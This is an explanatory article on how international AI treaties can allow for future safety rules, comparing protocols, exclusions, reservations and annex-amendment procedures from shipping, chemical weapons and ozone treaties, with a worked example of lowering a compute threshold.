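# How international AI agreements can provide for future safety rules

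## Why an AI agreement has to provide for rules not yet written

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a text in which states promise one another to develop, use or supervise the technology in certain ways. Some agreements are treaties, which bind states under international law, and others are declarations, which carry only political weight. People apply both kinds years after they are drafted, and with AI that delay matters more than usual. States take years to negotiate and ratify a treaty, while the abilities of AI systems, their risks and the safety measures that work against those risks all change within months. An agreement that lists only the safety rules in place when it is signed will probably be out of date before it takes effect. Much of the drafters' work therefore goes into providing for rules that have not yet been written.

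States have only recently begun to make such agreements. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, adopted the first binding treaty on AI. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, in which 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an international institution for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave states a year to develop a framework for managing AI risk.

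Guterres wanted that framework to be "principles-based" and to have independent oversight. He suggested that states start with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Speaking to reporters at the close of the summit, he made a more modest call to "begin discussions", quoted in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The summit produced a political appeal but no agreement, and Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

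A year would be very quick. The Council of Europe dates its work on an AI treaty to 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, when a committee began to study whether a treaty was feasible. The text took until 2024. Talks on autonomous weapons have been slower still. Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation, said in an interview with Mark Leon Goldberg that they began in Geneva in 2014. Shortly before the Barbados summit, states extended the talks to 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung.

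Over such a period even the subject of the talks can change. Dwan, who helped negotiate the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, recalled that developing countries resisted its language on AI safety because they suspected that "safety" would become a reason to deny them the technology. She described the present readiness to discuss safety and risk management as very new. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) quotes the UN's scientific panel on AI, which warned in June 2026 that the technology is "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt".

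### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets the default rules for making and changing treaties. Many of these rules also apply, as customary international law, to states that never joined the convention. The convention is itself a fair example of how slowly treaties take effect. It was signed in May 1969 and entered into force on 27 January 1980, according to the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's edition, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980).

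The convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs, whatever its title, so a "convention", an "agreement" or a "protocol" can be a treaty. A state usually joins in two steps. By signing, it supports the text and, under Article 18, must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it makes clear that it will not join. By ratifying, it formally agrees to be bound. Before ratifying, a state may need to hold a vote in parliament, consult its ministries, check the treaty against existing law and pass new legislation. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article whose title means "easy to sign, harder to keep", attributes the delays in AI treaties to these steps.

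Ratifying a treaty may bind nobody at first, because the treaty enters into force only when the conditions in its text are met. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, three of them from the Council's member states, and then a wait of at least three months, according to LexBlog. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, and no one else had ratified by September 2026, according to Portfolio, so the convention could not enter into force before January 2027. Once a treaty is in force, it binds its parties, the states that have accepted it, and creates no obligations for others without their consent.

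A treaty often has more than one layer. The main text sets out the aims, institutions and general duties. An annex is an attachment, usually a list, a set of numbers or a procedure. It counts as part of the treaty, but the parties can agree on an easier way to change it. A protocol is a later treaty made under an earlier one, and it binds only the states that accept it.

### What it takes to change the text

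Changing the main text requires an amendment, and under Article 39 of the Vienna Convention an amendment is an agreement like any other. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, states have to negotiate, sign and ratify the amendment. Under Article 40, the amendment does not bind an existing party that does not accept it.

Suppose fifty states agree to run a certain safety test on every frontier model, and developers then learn to build models that pass the test without being safe. The fifty negotiate a better test, but only thirty ratify the amendment. The other twenty can keep the old test for as long as they choose. Two versions of the treaty are now in force, and the original still governs relations between the thirty and the twenty. A state that joins later becomes a party to the amended treaty unless it expresses a different intention, but the original governs its dealings with the twenty.

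Under Article 41, some of the parties may instead change the treaty among themselves alone. If the treaty does not address such changes, they may do so only if the change does not affect the other parties' rights and duties or undermine the object and purpose of the treaty as a whole.

These rules are defaults, as Article 40 opens with "Unless the treaty otherwise provides". Drafters may therefore write a faster procedure into the original treaty. For example, they may agree that a change takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object, which lawyers call tacit acceptance. States consent to the procedure once, in advance, and do not have to ratify each change made under it.

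### Reservations, exceptions and exclusions

Reservations, exclusions and exceptions all limit what a treaty requires. A reservation is a statement by one state, made when it joins, that a provision will not apply to it or will apply differently. An exclusion (or carve-out) is a provision all the parties agree on that puts an activity or a type of national measure outside the treaty's obligations. An exception is also part of the agreed text, but it excuses a measure that would otherwise be a breach, and only if the state meets certain conditions.

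The difference between an exclusion and an exception matters in a dispute. Suppose the parties to an agreement promise to admit one another's AI products to their markets, and one of them bans a foreign model as unsafe. If the agreement excludes national AI safety laws, the ban falls outside it and the state does not have to justify the ban. If the agreement has only an exception for those laws, the ban conflicts with the promise, and the state has to show that it met the exception's conditions, for instance that the ban was necessary to prevent serious harm.

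The Vienna Convention limits reservations. Under Article 19, a treaty may forbid them or allow only certain ones, and where it does neither, Article 19(c) rules out any reservation that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. This rule is weaker in practice because the convention does not say who decides whether a reservation is compatible, and under Article 20 a state that raises no objection within twelve months generally counts as having accepted the reservation. Lawyers dispute whether such silence can make a reservation valid if Article 19(c) forbids it.

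A more important limit for AI agreements is that Article 19(c) does not cover exemptions written into the treaty itself. Suppose a treaty is meant to stop developers from releasing untested frontier models, and one state joins but declares that the testing duty will not cover any model its own government considers important to national security. That reservation should fail under Article 19(c), because it would let the state avoid the whole treaty at will. But if all the negotiators wrote the same exemption into the text, Article 19(c) would not apply, since a reservation is by definition the statement of a single state, and the exemption would be valid law.

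No other rule of the convention fills the gap. Under Article 42, a state can challenge a treaty's validity only on the grounds the convention provides, such as error, fraud, coercion, a defect in the authority to consent, or conflict with a peremptory norm (a rule so basic that no state may contract out of it). Those grounds do not include a provision that defeats the rest of the treaty. States are free to make a treaty that commits them to very little, or one whose later articles cancel its main commitments.

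Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its words in their context and in the light of its object and purpose. This can narrow a vague exclusion but not a clear one. A clear exclusion can even undercut an appeal to the treaty's purpose, because interpreters infer that purpose partly from the text, and a government can argue that the parties never meant to cover the excluded activity. Interpretation helps least when a provision is self-judging, meaning that the state invoking it also decides whether its conditions are met, as in the national security example. Drafters therefore have to guard against loopholes themselves.

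### Adding obligations and protecting national rules

An AI treaty can leave room for future safety rules in two ways. It can let its parties add shared safety obligations, such as a new test that every party must require from 2028. It can also keep its own provisions from blocking safety rules that a state adopts by itself.

The second need is to keep the agreement from blocking later safety rules, because AI agreements may also contain promises about trade and access. The developing countries that Dwan described wanted assurance that they could obtain the technology, and a state that later restricts exports of a dangerous model could breach such a promise. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Barbados summit, as dpa-AFX reported, that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security. A government that followed his advice would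 be restricting access to its market on safety grounds, and its trade commitments would need to permit that.

| Drafting method | Adds shared obligations later? | Protects a state's own safety rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Yes, for the states that accept it | No |
| Annex with an easier procedure for change | Yes, within the subject of the annex | No |
| Trigger (an agreed event or measurement) | Yes: a duty already in the text starts to apply | No |
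| Exclusion for national safety measures | No | Yes, without further justification |
| Exception | No | Yes, if the state meets the conditions |
| Reservation | No | Only for the state that makes it |
| Non-binding standard | States can revise it quickly, but it creates no legal duty | It does not restrict them in the first place |

Doing one of these jobs well does not accomplish the other. A treaty with an excellent procedure for adding protocols can still make a state's stricter test unlawful, and a broad exclusion for national rules does not oblige a careless government to adopt any. Guterres's framework would need to do both jobs. He asked for shared safety measures, but according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), he also wanted to strengthen national approaches without assuming "a one-size-fits-all model".

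Excluding an activity, such as military AI, narrows the agreement. Rules added later will probably leave out that activity too, unless the parties reopen the question of scope.

### Too little flexibility and too much

Scholars call all of these provisions flexibility mechanisms. *Flexibility in International Agreements*, a survey of the research by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, compares them to insurance. A government that cannot foresee how burdensome a treaty will be is more willing to join, and to accept demanding obligations, if it can adjust or leave when things turn out badly. If the treaty allows too little flexibility, some states stay out, and those that join may violate it when it becomes more burdensome. If it allows too much, governments use that flexibility whenever compliance is inconvenient. Other governments expect this and put less effort into complying themselves,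 until the commitment has little effect.

Uncertainty strengthens the case for flexibility. Helfer cites a conjecture by Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal that treaties become more flexible as their makers become less sure about the state of the world, and few subjects are as uncertain as AI. He also separates mechanisms that a state can use alone, such as reservations and self-judging exclusions, from those that require a collective decision, such as amendments. The first kind generally reduces risk only for the state that uses it.

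Drafters cannot count on governments using these provisions as intended. The world trade rules of 1947 let a country raise emergency barriers against a damaging surge of imports, but it had to compensate its trading partners or face retaliation. Helfer reports that countries invoked the provision 150 times between 1950 and 1994, while the use of compensation and retaliation dwindled to almost nothing. Countries were eventually restrained by having to prove that they met a set of conditions, which other members could challenge before a dispute body. Human rights treaties let governments suspend some rights in an emergency, and one study found that autocracies stepped up their abuses during emergencies while democracies did not. A similar provision in an AI treaty would probably work least well on the governments that need restraint most.

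Most of the mechanisms in Helfer's survey let a state do less than it promised. A government that fears AI will turn out more dangerous than expected wants instead to raise every state's obligations without negotiating a new agreement. But if a majority can tighten the rules too easily, a government that expects to be outvoted has good reason not to join. Protocols address that worry most directly, because each state decides whether to accept each one.

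## Principles first, detailed rules in later protocols

Protocols usually belong to a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims, principles and institutions and leaves the detailed rules to later instruments. The parties to the 1992 UN climate convention, for example, later adopted the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement under it. Governments that cannot agree on how to test a frontier model may still agree that someone should test it and that they should meet regularly to write the rules. A framework convention lets them commit to those points before they have negotiated the details.

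### How the method works

Negotiators first agree on the convention's aims, which later guide how governments and courts interpret the rules made under it. They define the terms that every protocol will use, such as "frontier model" and "serious incident", so that they do not have to argue over definitions in each new negotiation. They also add a few general duties, such as taking measures against severe risks from AI. These duties are vague, but they bind the parties as soon as the convention enters into force.

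The convention also creates a conference of the parties, a regular meeting of all member states that oversees the convention and opens negotiations on protocols, and a scientific body that assesses the evidence. It requires each government to tell the others what its developers are building and which safety rules it has adopted. The parties should then be able to negotiate protocols with a common set of facts that they lacked when they signed the convention. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), from the China-based World Internet Conference, offers the UN's climate science panel as a model for linking scientific assessments to regular updates of AI safety standards. It also proposes building up states' obligations gradually, through conventions and similar instruments, under a UN platform.

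When the conference judges that a subject is ready, it opens negotiations on a protocol. The protocol enters into force once enough parties have ratified it. A party that refuses to ratify keeps its seat in the conference, still has to report, and can accept the protocol years later.

The convention can let a large majority of the conference adopt a protocol's text, since no state has to accept the protocol afterward. If the convention requires consensus, one government can stop the others from agreeing on a rule that would not have applied to it without its consent.

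*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, sets out a detailed plan of this kind for AI. The convention would contain little more than an objective, a set of principles and a conference of the parties, so that states could agree on it quickly. The paper sketches nine possible protocols, on subjects from sharing AI's benefits to its military use, and would give early priority to one on public safety. That protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers. The lowest would need no common rules, and the second would need licences based on common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop systems in the third tier, and nobody could develop those in the fourth until adequate safeguards existed. Most governments would find this protocol much harder to accept than the convention.

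### The case for a framework convention on AI

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, the legal scholars Villalobos and Maas examine whether this method suits AI. They define a framework convention as a treaty, generally multilateral, that sets up a two-step process in which later protocols specify obligations the treaty leaves underspecified. Each party must meet its obligations even if the others do not. Such a convention normally has clauses that set objectives, make broad commitments, and create a conference and a secretariat. Other treaties have these clauses too, but the two-step process distinguishes a framework convention. Villalobos and Maas contrast it with a "piecemeal approach", in which states regulate one part of a problem as it stands during the negotiations and provide no way to continue.

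Their main argument for the method is political. Without a single convention, they think two rival treaties might emerge. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, with duties light enough to preserve their lead, while a group of developing countries, perhaps led by China, might agree on sharing benefits and on strict measures against risk. One convention could contain broad commitments on both subjects and leave the difficult details to protocols. A standing conference also assures smaller states a part in future negotiations, because it makes it harder for the leading powers to choose their partners issue by issue.

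Interest in AI is now wide enough for a convention of this breadth. At the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). These speeches don't commit governments to anything, but they suggest that governments would come to the talks.

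Villalobos and Maas also cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody knows enough about a young technology to regulate it well, but by the time its effects are clear it has become hard to change. A detailed treaty written in a hurry could lock in poor rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are so hard to amend. With a framework convention, states can set up the institutions early and write the detailed rules when they know more. The convention's general duties also tend to set only a minimum, so governments can adopt stricter rules at home.

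Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that some governments will treat the minimum as all they need to do, and that protocols may take years to arrive, as the climate convention's did. AI's risks may also be more immediate or harder to repair than those of climate change. Villalobos and Maas therefore doubt that vague duties alone are enough to start with. They cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück's point that states often choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, and the deadlock will remain when they negotiate the protocols. They also warn that a weak convention could create an illusion of comprehensive regulation and crowd out better solutions.

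Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid agreement, with detailed duties where states already agree and vague ones elsewhere. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste took this approach, regulating the transport of waste in detail and leaving liability to a later protocol. They would also have an international institution verify compliance from the start. The difficulty is finding enough agreement to write the detailed duties. They rely partly on UN resolutions calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which show agreement on a principle but very little on any rule.

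### Singapore's proposal

On 26 September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states "must explore all options", including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He offered no draft text, and IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) reported his remarks as a call for talks. Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026) reports that Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also urged a common legal framework in his UN address.

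Balakrishnan said that AI may need an international body with some of the functions of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states keep their nuclear commitments. He also called for rigorous testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways for people to intervene when those systems misbehave.

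CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports that, while governments still disagree, he also proposed starting with scientific cooperation on AI's capabilities and risks, comparable testing methods and rapid reporting of serious incidents across borders. Existing UN initiatives, such as the scientific panel on AI, could provide the foundations. He wanted every state to have a meaningful role, including those without advanced models or large budgets.

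Balakrishnan thought it too late to call for a halt to AI development because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the "huge financial incentives" for companies that already have frontier models. He wanted countries to keep investing while building safeguards. His two reasons explain why states would struggle to agree on a halt, but they do not show that a halt would be unwise. The same rivalry and incentives would work against a strict testing protocol. A framework convention avoids these obstacles at first because it requires so little of the leading powers, but the obstacles will return when states negotiate the protocols.

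A treaty to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities would also need separate, more detailed agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft of such a treaty, says that many details would likely stay outside the main agreement, as they do under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where each country settles the specifics of inspection with the IAEA.

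### Dividing the rules between the convention and its protocols

Suppose the drafters are deciding where to put four rules: a duty to report serious incidents, pre-deployment testing, a compute threshold (a limit or trigger based on the number of calculations used to train a model), and a ban on a named capability.

Incident reporting belongs in the main text of the agreement. An incident in one country can harm people in any other, so every party should have to report. The burden is small, and governments can accept it without first agreeing on which models are safe. The reports would also supply evidence for later rules. The World Internet Conference points to the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a state to give immediate notice of an accident that may affect other countries. The drafters could leave the reporting form to the conference of the parties.

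The rules on pre-deployment testing need to be split between the convention's main text and its first protocol. The main text can oblige each party to ensure that developers test frontier models before releasing them, while the protocol sets out which tests count, who runs them and what happens when a model fails. Governments do not yet have comparable testing methods, and a test that works on this year's models may not work on next year's. If the details are in a protocol, the parties can replace them without reopening the convention. They should not leave testing to a later protocol, because they would then have to rely on incident reports, which usually reveal a danger only after it has done harm.

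The compute threshold should go into the same first protocol, because governments need a way to identify the models that the testing duty covers. Before a model exists, a government can estimate how much computation its training will use, but it can measure the model's abilities only afterwards. Because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, a fixed number in the main text would soon cover the wrong models. The number can instead go in an annex to the protocol that is easier to amend.

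A ban on a specific capability will usually have to wait for a later protocol. To ban models that can copy themselves to other computers without permission, for example, drafters need an exact definition of the capability and a reliable way to measure it. The ban also achieves little unless the states whose developers are close to building such models accept it. If the ban is in the main text and those states object to it, they stay out of the whole convention, including its rules on incident reporting.

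States have used a separate protocol to add detailed rules to an existing treaty before. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its parties adopted a protocol on blinding laser weapons in October 1995, and it entered into force in July 1998, according to the treaty record on vLex.

Villalobos and Maas would put some bans in the main text, on points where they believe agreement exists. One of their examples is a ban on highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so that ban could cover products in everyday use, and few governments would sign it. A narrower ban, for instance on releasing models that help amateurs make biological weapons, has a better chance of being adopted.

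### When states sign the principles and go no further

A government can ratify a framework convention, take credit for acting on AI and refuse every protocol. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) observes that many AI initiatives already stop at voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers eight jurisdictions that had negotiated or signed the Council of Europe's convention. The convention gave them no duty directed at general-purpose AI.

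A government can also use its seat in negotiations to weaken the rules that others want. The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and 130 countries have signalled support for a new treaty. At a meeting in September 2026, American and Russian representatives pushed to delete or dilute widely supported provisions, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026).

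Drafters can address this by adopting the first protocol together with the convention. Mediterranean states did this in 1976 with the Barcelona Convention against marine pollution. Its text, the *Convention for the Protection of the Mediterranean Sea Against Pollution*, refers to protocols opened for signature at the same time, and the European Commission (1976) listed two, on dumping from ships and aircraft and on cooperation in pollution emergencies. UNEP's *Contracting Parties* lists 21 states and the EU as parties to the convention. The early protocols evidently did not deter most of the region from joining, though both covered narrow subjects and the states shared one polluted sea.

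For AI, the main drawback of this reply is delay, since opponents of the protocol can hold up the convention as well. If the protocol is optional, few governments will stay out of the convention because of it. If every party has to accept it, the two texts amount to a single detailed treaty, which will lose some of the states that the framework was meant to attract. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that a core group could adopt the safety protocol first, but states left out of the negotiations may be slow to join. Villalobos and Maas note that Brazil did not join the Budapest Convention on cybercrime until 2022 and India still had not joined, partly because neither had taken part in negotiating it.

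Another reply is to set a minimum number of protocols. The CCW opened with three, and Article 4(3) of the United Nations text requires a joining state to consent to "any two or more", so no state can accept the CCW's principles alone. Each protocol a state accepts becomes an integral part of the convention for that state, and it can accept others at any time. The rule has not prevented wide membership. The UN's treaty record for the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* lists 128 parties.

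The word "any" weakens the rule. If an AI convention started with protocols on incident reporting, technical assistance and testing, a government that disliked testing would choose the other two. The CCW's minimum also applies only when a state joins, so it puts no pressure on existing parties to accept later protocols. The blinding-laser protocol had 109 parties in vLex's copy of the record, compared with 128 for the convention, although the two counts may date from different years.

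Drafters could make the testing protocol compulsory, but governments that object to testing would then stay out of the convention altogether and would not report incidents either. Even a weaker rule, that each party must accept at least two protocols, excludes a state that is willing to accept the principles and only one protocol. The rule also requires enough protocols to be ready when the convention opens, or a grace period in which new parties must accept them.

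A deadline for the first protocol deters fewer governments from joining. Villalobos and Maas suggest that the convention list protocols the parties must negotiate, perhaps within set periods. Governments can accept this easily because it commits them only to negotiate, but for the same reason the deadline may pass without a protocol.

Deadlines are also hard to add after a convention is adopted. In October 2026 seven CCW parties, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed twenty-five days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol on autonomous weapons due that year. Løvold expected the United States and Russia to resist any firm deadline and to seek a consensus rule that would in effect give each of them a veto. An AI convention would do better to set a deadline for its protocols, and a majority rule for adopting them, in its original text.

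Drafters could strengthen the deadline with a fallback rule. For example, if the parties had adopted no testing protocol within three years, every party would have to let outside experts test its developers' frontier models. Governments that wanted to avoid the fallback might negotiate seriously, but they might also decide not to join. The rule could also lead governments that preferred the fallback to any likely protocol to let the talks fail.

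Villalobos and Maas would offset such losses with economic incentives. A convention could make access to members' markets, or to some of AI's benefits, depend on compliance, much as the nuclear non-proliferation regime ties access to peaceful nuclear technology to its obligations. These incentives are weak unless the states with large markets and leading developers join, and those states have the most to lose from a strict protocol.

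## Rules in annexes that can be changed without a new treaty

Each new protocol needs its own round of ratifications, so protocols suit rules that states expect to keep for years. When a rule includes details that may need revising every year or two, drafters can put the duty in the main text and the numbers, lists and test methods in annexes that a treaty body can revise. This body is usually the meeting of all the parties, often with a smaller council or expert committee that prepares its decisions.

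An AI treaty built this way could put the duty to test frontier models in its main text and use separate annexes to set the size of model covered, the tests, and the laboratories that may run them. Parliaments would vote on the duty when they ratified the treaty, and the parties could later replace a test without changing the duty.

Putting rules in annexes also helps parties update them without reopening old bargains. When some parties want to amend a treaty's main text, the others can demand something in return on any subject the treaty covers. A proposal to change one number gives them much less to bargain over. For example, the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has an annex that rates how much harm the pesticide methyl bromide does. In 1995 the parties lowered that rating from 0.7 to 0.6, a change that takes up a single line in UNEP's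 *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*.

Limits on frontier AI would contain many details of this sort. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Such constraints need definitions, reporting forms and audit methods, and auditors will keep finding better methods. Before a government agrees to today's limits, it will also want to know who can change them.

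Treaties on shipping, chemical weapons and ozone each have a procedure for changing rules in their annexes without a new treaty. The procedures differ most in how they treat a state that disagrees with a change.

### Shipping: silence counts as acceptance

The 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets safety rules for merchant ships and keeps nearly all the detail in an annex. South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*, as published on acts.co.za, includes the convention as a schedule, with the text of Article VIII.

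Any party may propose a change. The head of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, circulates the proposal at least six months before the agency's Maritime Safety Committee considers it. All parties to the convention may take part in the committee's proceedings, including those that are not IMO members. The committee adopts the change if two-thirds of the parties present and voting support it and at least a third of all parties are present.

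Governments then have two years to object, unless two-thirds of those voting set a different period of at least one year. The change fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise, it counts as accepted and takes effect six months later for every party that has not objected.

A government that dislikes a change can therefore stay outside it, but the other parties then do not have to recognise its ships' safety certificates on the matters the change covers, so those ships may face checks in foreign ports that other ships avoid. A government that only needs more time can instead exempt itself for up to a year, or longer if two-thirds of the committee allowed it, and its ships' certificates remain fully recognised.

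Two-thirds of the parties must expressly accept any change to the convention's articles or to the first chapter of the annex, which contains the general rules on surveys and certificates. The change binds only the parties that accept it.

The convention's 1960 predecessor required express acceptance for every change. According to the text reproduced by i-law, an amendment took effect twelve months after two-thirds of the governments had accepted it. A government that did nothing therefore held an amendment back, whereas under the 1974 rule its inaction helps the amendment pass.

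### Chemical weapons: one objection forces a vote

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons. Its annexes list the chemicals that governments must control and set out how inspectors work. Article XV provides a simplified procedure for changing the annexes (*Article XV Amendments*, US government website for the convention).

Any party may send a proposed change to the Director-General of the organisation that runs the convention, who passes it on to all parties and has 60 days to evaluate its consequences. The Executive Council, a smaller body of elected member states, has 90 days to recommend that the parties adopt or reject the change. If the council recommends adoption and no party objects within the next 90 days, the change counts as approved without a vote of the parties.

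A single objection sends the proposal to the next session of the Conference, where all the parties sit. The Conference treats it as a matter of substance, so under the convention's voting rules it first seeks consensus and, if it finds none after a 24-hour pause, decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. The change takes effect for every party, with no right to opt out, 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, unless the council or the Conference chooses another period.

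Since no party can opt out, the drafters limited what the procedure can change. Parties can use it to change the lists of chemicals for any reason, but any other change must be administrative or technical. They cannot use it to change the rules on challenge inspections, in which one party demands an inspection of a site in another, or two sections of the rules on confidentiality. Those provisions need a formal amendment, which passes only if a majority of all parties vote for it and none vote against it. Once every party that voted for it has ratified it, the amendment binds all parties, including those that abstained.

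### Ozone: the vote binds the states that lost it

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can change its existing controls through what the treaty calls an adjustment. The rules for adjustments are in Article 2(9), and UNEP's *Article 2* has the version now in force.

Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties may adjust the ratings of the controlled chemicals or the amount and timing of cuts in production and consumption, but they must base any adjustment on periodic assessments by expert panels. Article 2(9) does not specify who may propose an adjustment, and in practice parties do. The secretariat sends the proposed text to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will vote on it. The parties must try for consensus. If that fails, the adjustment needs two-thirds of those present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries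 voting. It then binds all parties, including those that voted against it, with no objection period or opt-out. It takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice, unless the decision sets another date.

Adjustments can impose heavy obligations. In 1997 the parties used one to require developed countries to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical.

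An adjustment cannot add a new substance to the Montreal Protocol's controls. That requires an amendment under Article 9 of the Protocol's parent treaty, the *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law), which is separate from the Vienna Convention on the law of treaties. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote and then ratification by two-thirds of the Protocol's parties. It takes effect 90 days later, and only for the parties that ratified it.

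In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties to the Montreal Protocol used both methods at one meeting. They adjusted the controls on chemicals already listed, and those changes bound every party, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. They also adopted an amendment that added new chemicals, including methyl bromide, and each state could decide whether to ratify the amendment. Because the amendment had brought methyl bromide into the treaty, the parties could order its phase-out by a vote five years later.

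### Lowering a threshold in a treaty of 60 parties

Suppose a treaty with 60 parties requires safety tests for every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations in a training run), and an annex sets this threshold. Some parties want to lower it to 10^25, a tenth of the old figure, because smaller models have become dangerous. When the parties vote, 40 are in favour, 14 are against and six are absent. The change needs two-thirds of the 54 votes cast, which is 36, so it passes.

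Under the shipping procedure, the vote comes at least six months after the proposal, and the shortest objection period the parties can choose is twelve months. All 14 opponents object, but it would take 21 objections to stop the change. With the shortest objection period, the lower threshold takes effect in month 24, six months after that period ends. It binds the 40 supporters and also the six absentees, because their silence counts as acceptance. The other 14 parties keep the old threshold. With the normal two-year objection period, the change takes effect in month 36.

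Weighting objections by computing capacity could reverse that result. An AI treaty might replace the tonnage rule with one that lets objectors with half of the world's AI computing capacity block a change. If two of the 14 opponents have that much between them, their objections keep the old threshold in place for all 60 parties.

Under the chemical weapons procedure, the council has until month 3 to make its recommendation, and the parties have until month 6 to object. If nobody objected, the lower threshold would apply from about month 12. But 14 governments oppose it and at least one of them will object, so the proposal goes to the Conference. If the Conference meets once a year, it votes between months 6 and 18. The 40 votes are enough to adopt the proposal, and the lower threshold binds all 60 parties six months later, between months 12 and 24.

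The ozone procedure is simpler. The parties vote in month 6, and the change binds all 60 of them in month 12. A proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the richer countries voting. Suppose 28 of 34 developing countries and 12 of 20 richer countries vote in favour. The proposal passes with 40 of the 54 votes. If three of those 12 richer countries voted against it instead, it would still have 37 votes, one more than the required 36, but it would fail because only nine of the 20 richer countries supported it.

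Without any of these procedures, the parties would need an ordinary amendment. If the treaty had the ozone rule for amendments, 40 of the 60 parties would have to ratify it. That is every government that voted in favour, so one slow parliament could hold up the rest for years.

| Procedure | What it takes | When the new threshold applies | Parties it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | 36 of 54 votes, then fewer than 21 objections | Month 24 at the earliest, month 36 by default | 46 |
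| Chemical weapons, no objection | No vote of the parties | About month 12 | 60 |
| Chemical weapons, one objection or more | 36 of 54 votes | Months 12 to 24 | 60 |
| Ozone adjustment | 36 of 54 votes, with a majority in each group | Month 12 | 60 |
| Ordinary amendment | 36 of 54 votes, then 40 ratifications | No fixed date | 40 |

These periods count from the day of the formal proposal, and governments usually negotiate for months before that. The periods also give developers notice, so a company that expects the lower threshold in month 12 can finish a large training run in month 11. SOLAS applies a change in its rules on ship structure only to ships whose construction begins after the change takes effect, which is sensible because rebuilding a hull is expensive. Testing a finished model costs far less than training it, so an AI treaty could apply the new threshold to models that developers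 have already trained.

### Rules that no parliament ratified

In the example, 14 governments voted against the lower threshold, but under two of the three procedures it binds them anyway. The largest developer in one of these countries trains its models with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. When the country's parliament ratified the treaty, the testing duty covered no company there. The lower threshold extends the duty to that developer, so the government has to set up and fund a testing office and probably pass a law. Parliament can still refuse, but the country would then be in breach of the treaty.

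Treaty law allows annexes to change without a new parliamentary vote because the parliament consented to the procedure when it ratified the treaty. But that consent means little unless legislators could roughly foresee the changes the procedure would allow. Those who ratified the Montreal Protocol could read the list of chemicals that an adjustment might affect. In an AI agreement, a tenfold cut in a threshold could extend the rules to companies, and whole countries, that nobody had in mind at ratification.

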